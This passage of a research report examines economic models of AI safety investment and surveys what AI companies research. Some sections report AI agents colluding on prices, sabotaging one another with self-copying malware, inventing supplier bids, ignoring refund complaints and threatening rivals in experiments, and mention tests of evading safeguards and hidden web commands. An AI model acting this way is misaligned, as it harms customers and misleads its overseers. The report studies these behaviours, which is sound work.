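With these figures, a minimum safety requirement between 37.5 and 50 that applies only to the product lowers safety. A higher minimum raises safety, but the provider then does just enough to keep the downstream firm in business and takes nearly all the profit. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* quotes Laufer calling this free riding, and gives third-party safety audits as an example of what a provider might cut.

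The last row shows that well-chosen rules for both companies can make both richer. They could not reach this result through an informal agreement, because once the provider had added its 50 points, the downstream firm would make $31.25 million by adding only 25, instead of $25 million, and the provider would be left with $12.5 million. The provider can foresee this, so it never adds the 50 points. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. A contract that fixed both safety levels would also work, if a court could measure them.

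Laufer and colleagues prove that, when safety is the only thing the companies invest in and costs rise as in the example, for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum will lower safety. They also found the effect in simulations where the companies invested in performance as well. The large drop in the table requires a split that doesn't respond to the rule. In their worked example, the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, and a minimum of 49 lowers safety by only one point. By the same formulas, a minimum of 40 would then not lower safety, because the companies would give the provider slightly less than 40 per cent of the revenue, and with that share it would prefer to keep investing.

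A minimum standard is also different from liability. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't settle whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes, but the example can be extended to liability. A negligence rule works much like a minimum because a firm that has taken the required care owes nothing, so a low standard of care for app developers alone could lead the provider to cut back in the same way. Strict liability would not have this effect. If the downstream firm paid $0.2 million in damages for each point by which its product fell short of 100, it would add 35 points whatever the provider did. The provider would gain nothing by cutting back and would still add its 25.

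When a harm passes from a model provider to a product, it matters which company bears the burden and in what form. The developer of a healthcare app might face a standard that looks strict while the provider of the app's language model does less safety work.

### Competition between a provider's customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models a market with one AI provider and at least two competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, and each firm then negotiates its own access fee with the provider. Each firm next decides how much safety training to add, and then how much to sell. Accidents cost the downstream firms money, through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider's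 training makes every firm's product safer, whereas a firm's own training helps only that firm.

Competition gives the downstream firms an extra reason to invest, because a firm with lower accident costs takes business from its rivals. For three agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that if one agency cut its accident costs by enough to earn an extra $50 million, $20 million of that would come at its two rivals' expense. The industry would gain only $30 million, but the agency invests as if the benefit were $50 million. If doubling the training data halves the accident rate, the agency aims for about 29 per cent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

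Tsoy also calculates the level of spending that is best for companies and consumers together. Three agencies this similar still spend less than that, even though the calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Competition pushes firms past that level only when there are more of them or their products are closer substitutes.

The provider, by contrast, invests too little in safety training, because the training benefits all the agencies but earns the provider a return only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose the provider captures half of the benefit and needs four times as much data to double the effect of its training. If the agencies also do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately, after the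 provider has made its investment.

#### Why liability can end up in the fee

Making the provider liable need not increase safety spending, because the companies can adjust the provider's fee to offset the change. Suppose an agency earns $100 million from using the model, before $20 million in accident costs. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the agency and the provider have $80 million to share. If they are equally good negotiators, the fee is $40 million and each keeps $40 million. A new law then moves $15 million of the accident costs to the provider. The two still have $80 million to share, so the fee rises to $55 million. The provider keeps $40 million after paying its damages, and the agency keeps $40 million after paying the fee and the remaining $5 million in accident costs. Their profits are unchanged, and so is their safety spending, because preventing an accident saves them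 as much in total as it did before.

This result depends on three things that hold in the model but often fail in practice.

- The companies have a contract. Two developers whose agents happen to meet online have no fee through which to pass on liability.
- The agency could have paid the damages itself. If it was judgment-proof, moving liability to a provider with money makes the pair pay for harm that they previously left with the victims.
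- The provider can insist on a minimum level of safety from the agency when they negotiate the fee. Tsoy adds this to the model for the case in which the provider is liable.

Dividing liability may do little harm along a supply chain of solvent companies with good contracts. The incentive problem described in the section on dividing liability should be worse between companies that have no dealings with each other.

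#### Why the weak rule does not backfire here

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for downstream firms never lowers total safety, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining.

One difference between the models concerns the downstream firm's costs. Laufer and colleagues assume that each additional point of safety is more expensive for the firm that adds it, so a firm whose provider does nothing stops at 25 points. Tsoy assumes that each additional batch of training data costs the same, so a downstream firm makes up for whatever the provider leaves undone, up to its own preferred level. If that level is 50 points, a legal minimum of 40 never affects its decision, and the provider cannot use the rule to shift work onto it.

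The other concerns the timing of the negotiations. In the earlier table, the revenue split is fixed before the provider invests, so the downstream firm bears the whole cost of the extra work. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider negotiates its fees after investing. If it has left a lot of safety work to its customers, the model is worth less to them, so they pay less for it.

Which version is more realistic probably depends on the customer. A large bank can negotiate its fee and may have the staff to retrain a model. A small app developer usually pays the listed price and can do less to fix a faulty model, which makes free riding by the provider more likely. Hopkins and colleagues found that a provider can make changes no downstream firm can undo, which also counts against Tsoy's assumption about costs.

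Tsoy's results apply only to errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. The model excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that a safety failure costs the firm whose product failed, which may not hold when a court cannot tell which of three agents left out an allergy.

### Releasing a product early or waiting

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to release a potentially dangerous technology in the first of two periods. A release reveals whether the technology is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that waits can run a private test and watch what happens to its rival. But a firm that releases early keeps most of the market when the other arrives later, provided its technology is safe. The key assumption is that the two technologies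 may share a flaw, so an accident with one firm's product suggests that the other's may also be unsafe.

Suppose each technology has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. A safe technology earns $100 million per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one leads to $490 million of liability. A firm that releases alone in the first period therefore loses $18 million on average in that period. Testing is perfect, so a firm that waits will know by the second period whether its technology is safe. A firm that releases first keeps 75 per cent of the market if its rival joins later, while two firms that release together share profits and liability equally. The table shows each firm's expected earnings over both periods, in millions of dollars.

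| | Both wait | One releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms' risks are independent | 48 each | 46 for the early firm, 32 for the other | 39 each |
| The technologies are either both safe or both unsafe | 40 each | 42 for the early firm, 20 for the other | 31 each |

When the risks are independent, a firm does better to do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival waits, waiting earns the firm $48 million and rushing earns $46 million. If the rival rushes, rushing earns $39 million and waiting earns $32 million. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both rush a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. When the technologies are the same, a firm earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get $31 million each instead of the $40 million each would get if both waited.

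Similarity has this effect because a head start is valuable only if both firms turn out to have a safe product. If only one product is safe, the firm that makes it has the market to itself whether or not it was first. Both products are safe 64 per cent of the time when the risks are independent and 80 per cent of the time when the technologies are identical. This raises the value of the head start from $16 million to $20 million, which is more than the $18 million loss. The overlap in companies' training data could therefore make them hurry, as well as exposing their customers to the same attacks.

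Competition can also make firms wait too long. In another version of the example, the technologies are identical, the test misses one danger in five, liability is $550 million and an early firm keeps only 55 per cent of the market. If both firms released early, each would expect to earn $25 million, compared with about $20 million if both waited. But a firm that waited while its rival went first would expect to earn $36 million, because it would learn from the rival's release whether the technology is safe. The rival would expect to earn only $14 million, so neither goes first.

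This is free riding on knowledge, as with published research, except that the knowledge comes from exposing the public to the product. "Too much waiting" here means only that the firms forgo profit. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, the best outcome is usually for both firms to wait.

In Choi and colleagues' model, a single firm chooses the right release date if its liability equals the harm to society divided by one plus the benefit consumers get per dollar of profit. If consumers gain a dollar for every dollar the firm earns, the firm should pay for half of the harm, because it receives only half of the benefit. With two firms, this liability does not prevent a race to the bottom unless a government also reduces the advantage of going first or the similarity of the technologies. Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for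 either, so they think direct regulation of releases may be justified.

Liability diffusion plays no part in this race. Each firm pays damages for its own product, and the cause of a harm is easy to prove. The firms would still race even if courts traced every harm perfectly.

### Racing for one prize

The last of the four models, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), describes several firms racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The key assumption is that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

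When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

An example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI would be worth $100 billion to the winner if there is no catastrophe, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion. The winner would lose $20 billion on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, a firm faces the same risk without the prize and loses $80 billion on average. If AGI is coming anyway, a firm is therefore $60 billion better off being the one to build it. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda similarly explains that because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit everyone, a firm may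 as well take part.

A worse catastrophe doesn't change this. If it cost every firm $400 billion, winning would be worth minus $100 billion and losing minus $160 billion, so the difference would still be $60 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when firms deploy AGI, because the catastrophe is part of every racer's payoff and its size cancels out. A penalty that only the responsible firm paid would not cancel out. In the example, a $100 billion penalty after a catastrophe would reduce the advantage of winning from $60 billion to $20 billion, but it would be difficult to collect from a company that the catastrophe had ruined.

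Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. The extra resources also reduce the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe when there are few enough firms that each still expects to gain from it, but increase that chance when there are more firms. This matters for any plan to help AI companies pay for safety, because a company can spend general support on developing AI faster.

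#### How much is due to shared harm?

In a race of this kind, each firm wants the prize, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. Only the second of these problems resembles liability diffusion. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two for three AI laboratories, each of which counts only a third of the danger its speed adds for the group.

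Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, laboratories that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 per cent. Gan then removes two causes of this difference in risk one at a time, the contest for the prize and the neglect of others' losses. Each cause's share depends on which is removed first, but averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference and the neglect for 35 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 per cent, the shares are 44 and 56 per cent.

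These figures are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at an assumed speed. The calculation still suggests that neither problem is small compared with the other, and that much of the race would continue even if a rule made each laboratory liable for all the danger it created.

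Gan also finds that if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. The same lack of reward discourages safety research. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep much of their work secret, and rivals abroad could use whatever they published.

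### Does adding firms reduce safety investment?

The models give different answers, partly because they add different kinds of firms.

| Model | Firms added | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | None; the main results have one provider and one downstream firm | No prediction |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | More customers of one provider | Each customer invests less and the provider invests more; the total can fall at first and later rise |
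| Choi and colleagues | A second developer | Releases can come too early or too late for the firms' joint profit |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More developers in a race | A larger share of resources goes to speed, and risk rises |

In Tsoy's model, with the same figures as before, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level each aims for by about 17 per cent, because each has a smaller business to protect. Competition still leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, since the profit-maximising level falls even faster. With more agencies, the provider can charge more customers for the same safety work, so it does more of it. With enough customers, it does so much that the agencies stop investing altogether.

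Tsoy outlines an extension of the model with several providers and expects that adding providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that customers cannot switch too easily. This is the sharpest disagreement with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who conclude that having more developers increases the danger.

The models' predictions differ because they reward firms for different things. Tsoy's agencies gain business by being safer, not by being early. In the AGI race, the first firm takes the prize, and safety slows it down. Real companies face both pressures. The pressure to be safe should be stronger for frequent errors that a customer can blame on a particular product, such as a chatbot's bad advice, while the pressure to be first should be stronger for new abilities whose dangers nobody has yet seen. In many harms involving several developers,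 customers cannot tell whose agent was safer, so safety wins a company little business.

These four models don't settle whether companies will pay for research that their rivals can use. They mostly concern how safe a firm makes its own product, or when the firm releases it. The provider's safety training in Tsoy's model comes closest to shared research, but the provider can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay.

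Tsoy's formulas show how much a firm could give up by publishing its research. If one of the three travel agencies discovered how to cut accident costs by the amount in the earlier example, it would gain $50 million by keeping the findings to itself. If it published them and its rivals cut their costs equally, it would gain only $30 million, because it would win no business from its rivals.

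## What AI companies do and do not research

In Tsoy's model, a travel agency gains more by keeping its safety findings private than by publishing them. Real AI companies nevertheless publish a good deal of safety research. The topics they choose help test step 4 of the argument, the claim that each developer funds too little research into multi-developer harms.

### Eighty papers from three companies

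For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

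| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how human feedback trains a model | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Building misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
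| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control (limiting the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer) | 0 |

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each kind. Studying failures that involve several companies' systems does less to protect a company's reputation than studying failures of its own system alone, because it may not be obvious whom to blame when several systems fail together. Unclear responsibility also makes it hard for governments to write effective rules, which gives companies less reason to prepare for them. However, customers will value agents that cooperate well, which gives companies a reason to do this research. On balance, Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities.

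This is close to liability diffusion, but it concerns reputation and regulation rather than damages. Delaney and colleagues mention legal liability only when they discuss deliberately misbehaving models. There they see a risk that a company's research will be used against it in court, the same risk Wagner found for chemical manufacturers.

Two other rows of the table complicate the argument. The three companies also had no papers on control, even though control concerns a company's own models and there would be little doubt about who was responsible for a failure. A category can evidently be empty for reasons unrelated to liability diffusion. The interpretability row complicates step 4. The companies produced 19 papers on the subject even though rivals can use published findings about how models work, so free riding alone does not stop them from funding shared knowledge.

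### What the count missed

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero understates the work on interacting agents. DeepMind had a game theory and multi-agent research team and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents. The count excluded the papers on Melting Pot and similar work because, for example, the first author was from another institution or the title lacked the right search terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports this research.

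In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data also missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. One of the study's authors replied that neither search had found those papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. The study also counted some of Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website calls them papers, but left out DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. Stein-Perlman objected that counting papers ignores their quality.

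These problems matter because many of the categories contain very few papers. Two more papers would have put multi-agent safety level with safety by design. The problems also most affected the output of DeepMind, the company with the most work on interacting agents. The study is therefore good evidence that the three companies published little on multi-agent safety, but not that they published nothing.

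### Little research on AI in everyday use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered more companies and a longer period. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Companies accounted for 383 of these papers and universities for 795. For much of the analysis, they divided the credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper.

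Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. From keyword searches of titles and abstracts, they estimated that only 4 per cent of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance or copyright. They attribute this to commercial incentives, since research on a product in use may reveal problems that put off customers or attract regulators.

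But the universities' share was only 6 per cent, and universities have no AI products to protect. Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation, that only the companies have detailed records of how people use their models, and it fits both figures better. A lack of data would hinder research on interactions between companies' agents even more, because no single company holds all the records.

Strauss and colleagues also found little or no published research on how many firms add their own safeguards when they build on a provider's model, or how well they do it. This gap affects harms that pass from the provider to the firm's product, because the firm may not get the safeguards that the provider includes in its own app. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people using Anthropic's app but not its business customers.

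### What experts think is worth funding

Neither of these studies shows that the missing research is worth paying for. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and each rated areas in the fields they knew.

The respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

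Every multi-agent topic in the survey ranked in the top 30. Measuring and testing groups of agents ranked seventh, with average ratings of 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability, which gave it a promise score of 18.35. Multi-agent security ranked eighth, and safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions ranked eleventh.

The exact rankings of these three topics are unreliable because only six or seven people rated each one. Multi-agent testing would have dropped from seventh to fourteenth if one of its seven raters had scored its importance two points lower. Specialists may also overrate their own field, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous.

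A high score is also not evidence that companies neglect a topic. Tests of whether AI models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second in the survey, and leading companies already run them. The survey does support the view that modest funding could achieve something in multi-agent safety, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years.

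*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies. It does not score or fund its priorities. Its priorities for AI agents in the economy include adversarial testing of several agents together and ways to identify agents so that people can trace their actions. According to the report, researchers know how to train simpler AI systems to cooperate more reliably but have not yet applied these techniques to the most advanced models. The report also describes failures between agents as hard to demonstrate in a laboratory because they often emerge unexpectedly.

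### New work since 2024

The leading companies have since published much more on interacting agents. Google DeepMind researchers produced three papers in six months. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how to design markets in which agents trade faster than people can supervise, for instance by using auctions to allocate resources. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that human-level AI will first appear as a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. It proposes keeping such groups in simulated economies wholly or partly sealed off from the real one, where the agents are audited and have reputations.

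*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) addresses a problem like the one in the dinner order example, where three companies' agents passed on a task and lost the information about the customer's allergy. In its framework, an agent that delegates a task also settles who has authority over it and who is accountable for the result. All three papers propose frameworks that could apply to agents from different companies. Microsoft released *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment for studying markets of agents.

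Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

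Anthropic also gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes with malware that copied itself. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, while most runs with two older models ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement.

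All of these agents were Claude models. Anthropic points out that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In a separate test, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of work the same name. Sellers running the same model may agree on a common price more easily than sellers running different companies' models. Truces might be harder to reach between different models, since one agent that keeps fighting is enough to prolong a conflict. Experiments on a single company's agents cannot confirm or rule out either possibility.

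#### A test with three companies' models

Andon Labs, an outside company, has tested models from different developers together in a simulation where the models run competing vending machines. The trade publication Vending Times describes a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in which the models could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Over the simulated year, Claude broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude also invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

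Price agreements between these models were evidently fragile, which is good for shoppers, though the set-up differs too much from Anthropic's experiment to compare the two directly. The test also weakens the incentive problem that Delaney and colleagues described, because Andon Labs can count each model's broken agreements and the press then reports them under the developer's name. In a real market, a customer might never learn which agent had cheated.

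Developers do seem to respond. Anderson recounts that Claude had earlier lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in this simulation. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. It left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared, but the results for Opus 5 suggest that the problem returned.

Such tests are still rare in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent testing in them, the vending simulation and some basic tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic put the basic tests in the chapter on capabilities, with its tests of web research and programming. The card's chapters on agent safety and alignment have no section on interactions between agents.

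### Inside one company and between companies

The gap that Delaney and colleagues found has narrowed, but mainly for agents from the same developer, where there is little doubt whom to blame. Liability diffusion would predict this pattern. Work on agents from one company includes controlled experiments, tests in a system card and new training methods. Anderson reports that the multi-agent training that companies have disclosed covers only agents that work under a coordinating agent. Work on agents from different companies consists mostly of proposals, and an outside firm ran the clearest experiment.

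Research on a company's own agents is more profitable than research on how they interact with a rival's. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 Claude agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software. Agents working alone had found only 12 of these. A company can sell the ability to find such flaws, but it has less to gain from learning how its agents and a rival's might together raise the price of a product such as coffee.

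Hidden commands in web pages are a useful comparison because they involve an outsider but leave little doubt about which AI company made the agent that obeyed. Anthropic tests for this weakness extensively. The Opus 5 system card covers attacks on the model while it writes code, operates a computer and browses the web, and outside testers took part. This fits the idea that companies study harms people will blame them for, but it fits just as well with the simpler idea that customers won't buy an agent that strangers can hijack.

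Anthropic's pricing experiment counts against the strongest version of the argument. When AI agents collude on prices, shoppers pay more and the sellers using the agents profit. Published results could also help someone sue Anthropic. A company guided only by its expected liability would have had little reason to run the experiment, let alone publish the results.

### Other explanations for the gap

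At least four other explanations could account for the shortage of research on interactions between companies' agents.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Liability diffusion | Research on failures between companies lags even after such interactions become common | It lags, but the interactions are new |
| Few agents in use before 2025 | Research grows as people use more agents | It grew in 2025 and 2026 |
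| An immature field | Proposals come before experiments, and other new topics start slowly too | Both are true |
| No access to rivals' models | Nobody tests several companies' models together | Andon Labs did |
| Confidentiality | Companies do the research but don't publish it | Difficult to check |

The shortage of deployed agents probably explains much of the zero in 2024. Casper and Mindermann describe a sharp increase in the deployment of agents in 2025, after the period that Delaney and colleagues covered. Even in 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* noted that most cases involved teams of agents run by a single party, and that interactions between different parties' agents were only beginning to emerge. A company that studied whatever its customers were using would therefore have started with its own agents,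 which is also what liability diffusion predicts. This explanation will weaken with time. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has already had 2.6 million registered agents, although registrations don't show how many were active or whose models they used.

The field's immaturity can be judged by comparing it with control, which was also an empty category in 2024. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had developed much of the early work on control, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach by 2025. The alignment chapter of the Opus 5 system card includes two tests of whether the model can evade safeguards, a central concern of control research. At least one leading company therefore includes control in its safety testing, while interactions between agents are still classed under capabilities. Unclear blame might explain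 the difference, but so might the fact that a company can study control using only its own models.

Lack of access is only a partial explanation. Anyone can pay to use most companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. But a company cannot retrain a rival's model or read its logs, so it can discover that two agents fail together but fix only its own. Delaney and colleagues add that developers might have to cooperate to test a remedy, and that antitrust and trade secret concerns could get in the way. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), its June announcement of a joint funding call, that no lab could solve multi-agent safety on its own.

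Companies may also be doing research they do not publish. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may want to keep findings from competitors or foreign governments, or may not want the trouble of writing a paper. Unpublished research would still leave a shortage of shared knowledge, but paying companies to publish existing findings could cost far less than funding the same research again.

A law requiring signed logs of every exchange between agents would help to separate liability diffusion from the other explanations, because it would make blame much easier to assign without changing companies' access to rivals' models. If research on failures between different companies' agents increased soon afterwards, and research on companies' own teams of agents did not increase as much, that would be good evidence that unclear blame had been holding back the first kind of research.

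## Evidence from other shared technical systems

AI agents from different companies haven't interacted for long enough to show whether unclear blame holds back safety research, but other shared technical systems have longer records. Open-source software, automated trading and prescription drugs have produced harms that involved several parties, while the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 came from a single supplier. Firms neglected some of these risks because responsibility was shared, and others because the software was free or a contract limited what the supplier owed. Two models from the economics of security help distinguish these causes.

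### How the efforts of several firms combine

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways the safety of a shared system can depend on the efforts of several parties. Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of their efforts, as when many builders strengthen one city wall. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, because attackers climb the wall at its lowest point. Under best shot, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

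Suppose a failure of a shared payment system would cost firm A $20 million and firm B $10 million. Without any effort to prevent it, the chance of failure is 50 per cent. Each unit of effort costs $1 million, and the first four units reduce the chance to 30, 18, 10 and 6 per cent in turn. Acting alone, A would pay for three units, because the third reduces its expected loss by $1.6 million and the fourth by only $0.8 million. Acting alone, B would pay for two.

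| How efforts combine | What the firms do separately | What would be best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A pays for 3 units and B for none | 4 units between them |
| Weakest link | 2 units each at most | 3 units each |
| Best shot | Only one firm pays, either A for 3 units or B for 2 | 4 units from one firm |

In the total-effort case, B contributes nothing because it would gain little by adding a fourth unit to A's three. In the weakest-link case, neither firm can free ride, because effort achieves nothing unless the other firm matches it. The firms may still do too little, since B stops at two units and A has no reason to go further. They may also do nothing if each expects the other to do nothing.

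Varian also shows that when more identical firms join a system under total effort, their combined effort stays the same even though the amount that would be best for the group grows. Under weakest link, the best outcome firms can reach by choosing their effort separately is also the best for the group, however many firms there are.

Published research resembles the total-effort or best-shot case, since one good explanation of why agents misread orders is useful to every developer. Refusing to help with a break-in is closer to the weakest-link case, because attackers will take each step to whichever company's model allows it. Free riding should therefore be a bigger problem for research than for refusals. According to Varian, a legal standard suits the weakest-link case better than strict liability, because each firm then knows how much effort to expect from the others.

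Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, examine how one firm's carelessness can make another's protection less valuable. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening its own passengers' bags doesn't protect it from a bag transferred from another airline, which is how a bomb reached Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

In the illustration, an explosion costs an airline $1,000 and screening costs $185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 per cent chance of a bomb from its own passengers and a 10 per cent chance of passing one to the other airline. The table shows an airline's expected cost in dollars.

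| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

An airline saves $15 by screening if the other airline screens too, but loses $5 by screening if the other doesn't. Either both will therefore screen or neither will. Each would be $95 better off if both screened than if neither did, and neither would then want to stop. The airlines need assurance that the other will screen more than they need a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could provide that assurance by requiring its members to screen.

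The problem is worse on computer networks, because a bomb explodes only once but a virus can infect every machine. With the same probabilities and losses, their formula implies that protecting one computer is worth $180 if one other computer is unprotected, about $77 if nine others are, and about $1 if 49 others are. Likewise, a developer might gain little from taking care if its agent deals with the agents of many careless companies.

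A footnote describes an exception, El Al, which screened transferred bags as well as its own and so depended less on other airlines. AI companies can protect themselves in a similar way, as Anthropic does when it tests whether its agents obey hidden commands. They have much less incentive to research how their own agents endanger others. Both models treat protection as something firms already know how to buy, although *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) reports that the framework also covers some aspects of research and development.

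### Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone can use and modify, usually without payment. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords. The flaw had gone unnoticed for two years.

People knew which developer had written the faulty code and that the OpenSSL team had reviewed it. Websites and their users bore the harm. Any large company that used OpenSSL could have studied its public code, but hardly any had paid for that work.

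Soon after the discovery, Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project through the OpenSSL Software Foundation, said that the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and that its total income had never exceeded $1 million a year. Most of this income came from customers who wanted a particular feature or service, and their contracts rarely covered code review or routine maintenance. All but one member of the team had another full-time job. ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code.

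Government money had not solved the problem. US defence agencies had supported OpenSSL for a decade, but they paid for certification under a federal standard, which Marquess thought did nothing to improve the quality of the main software. The foundation was also short of qualified developers, and none of the few it had were free to work on about $100,000 of contracts it had already signed.

After Heartbleed, companies paid quickly. eWeek reported that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, asked each participating company for $100,000 a year for three years. It had raised $5.4 million within about two months of the disclosure, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). The Linux Foundation (2014) listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Facebook among the contributors. The fund paid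 for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and also supported other projects.

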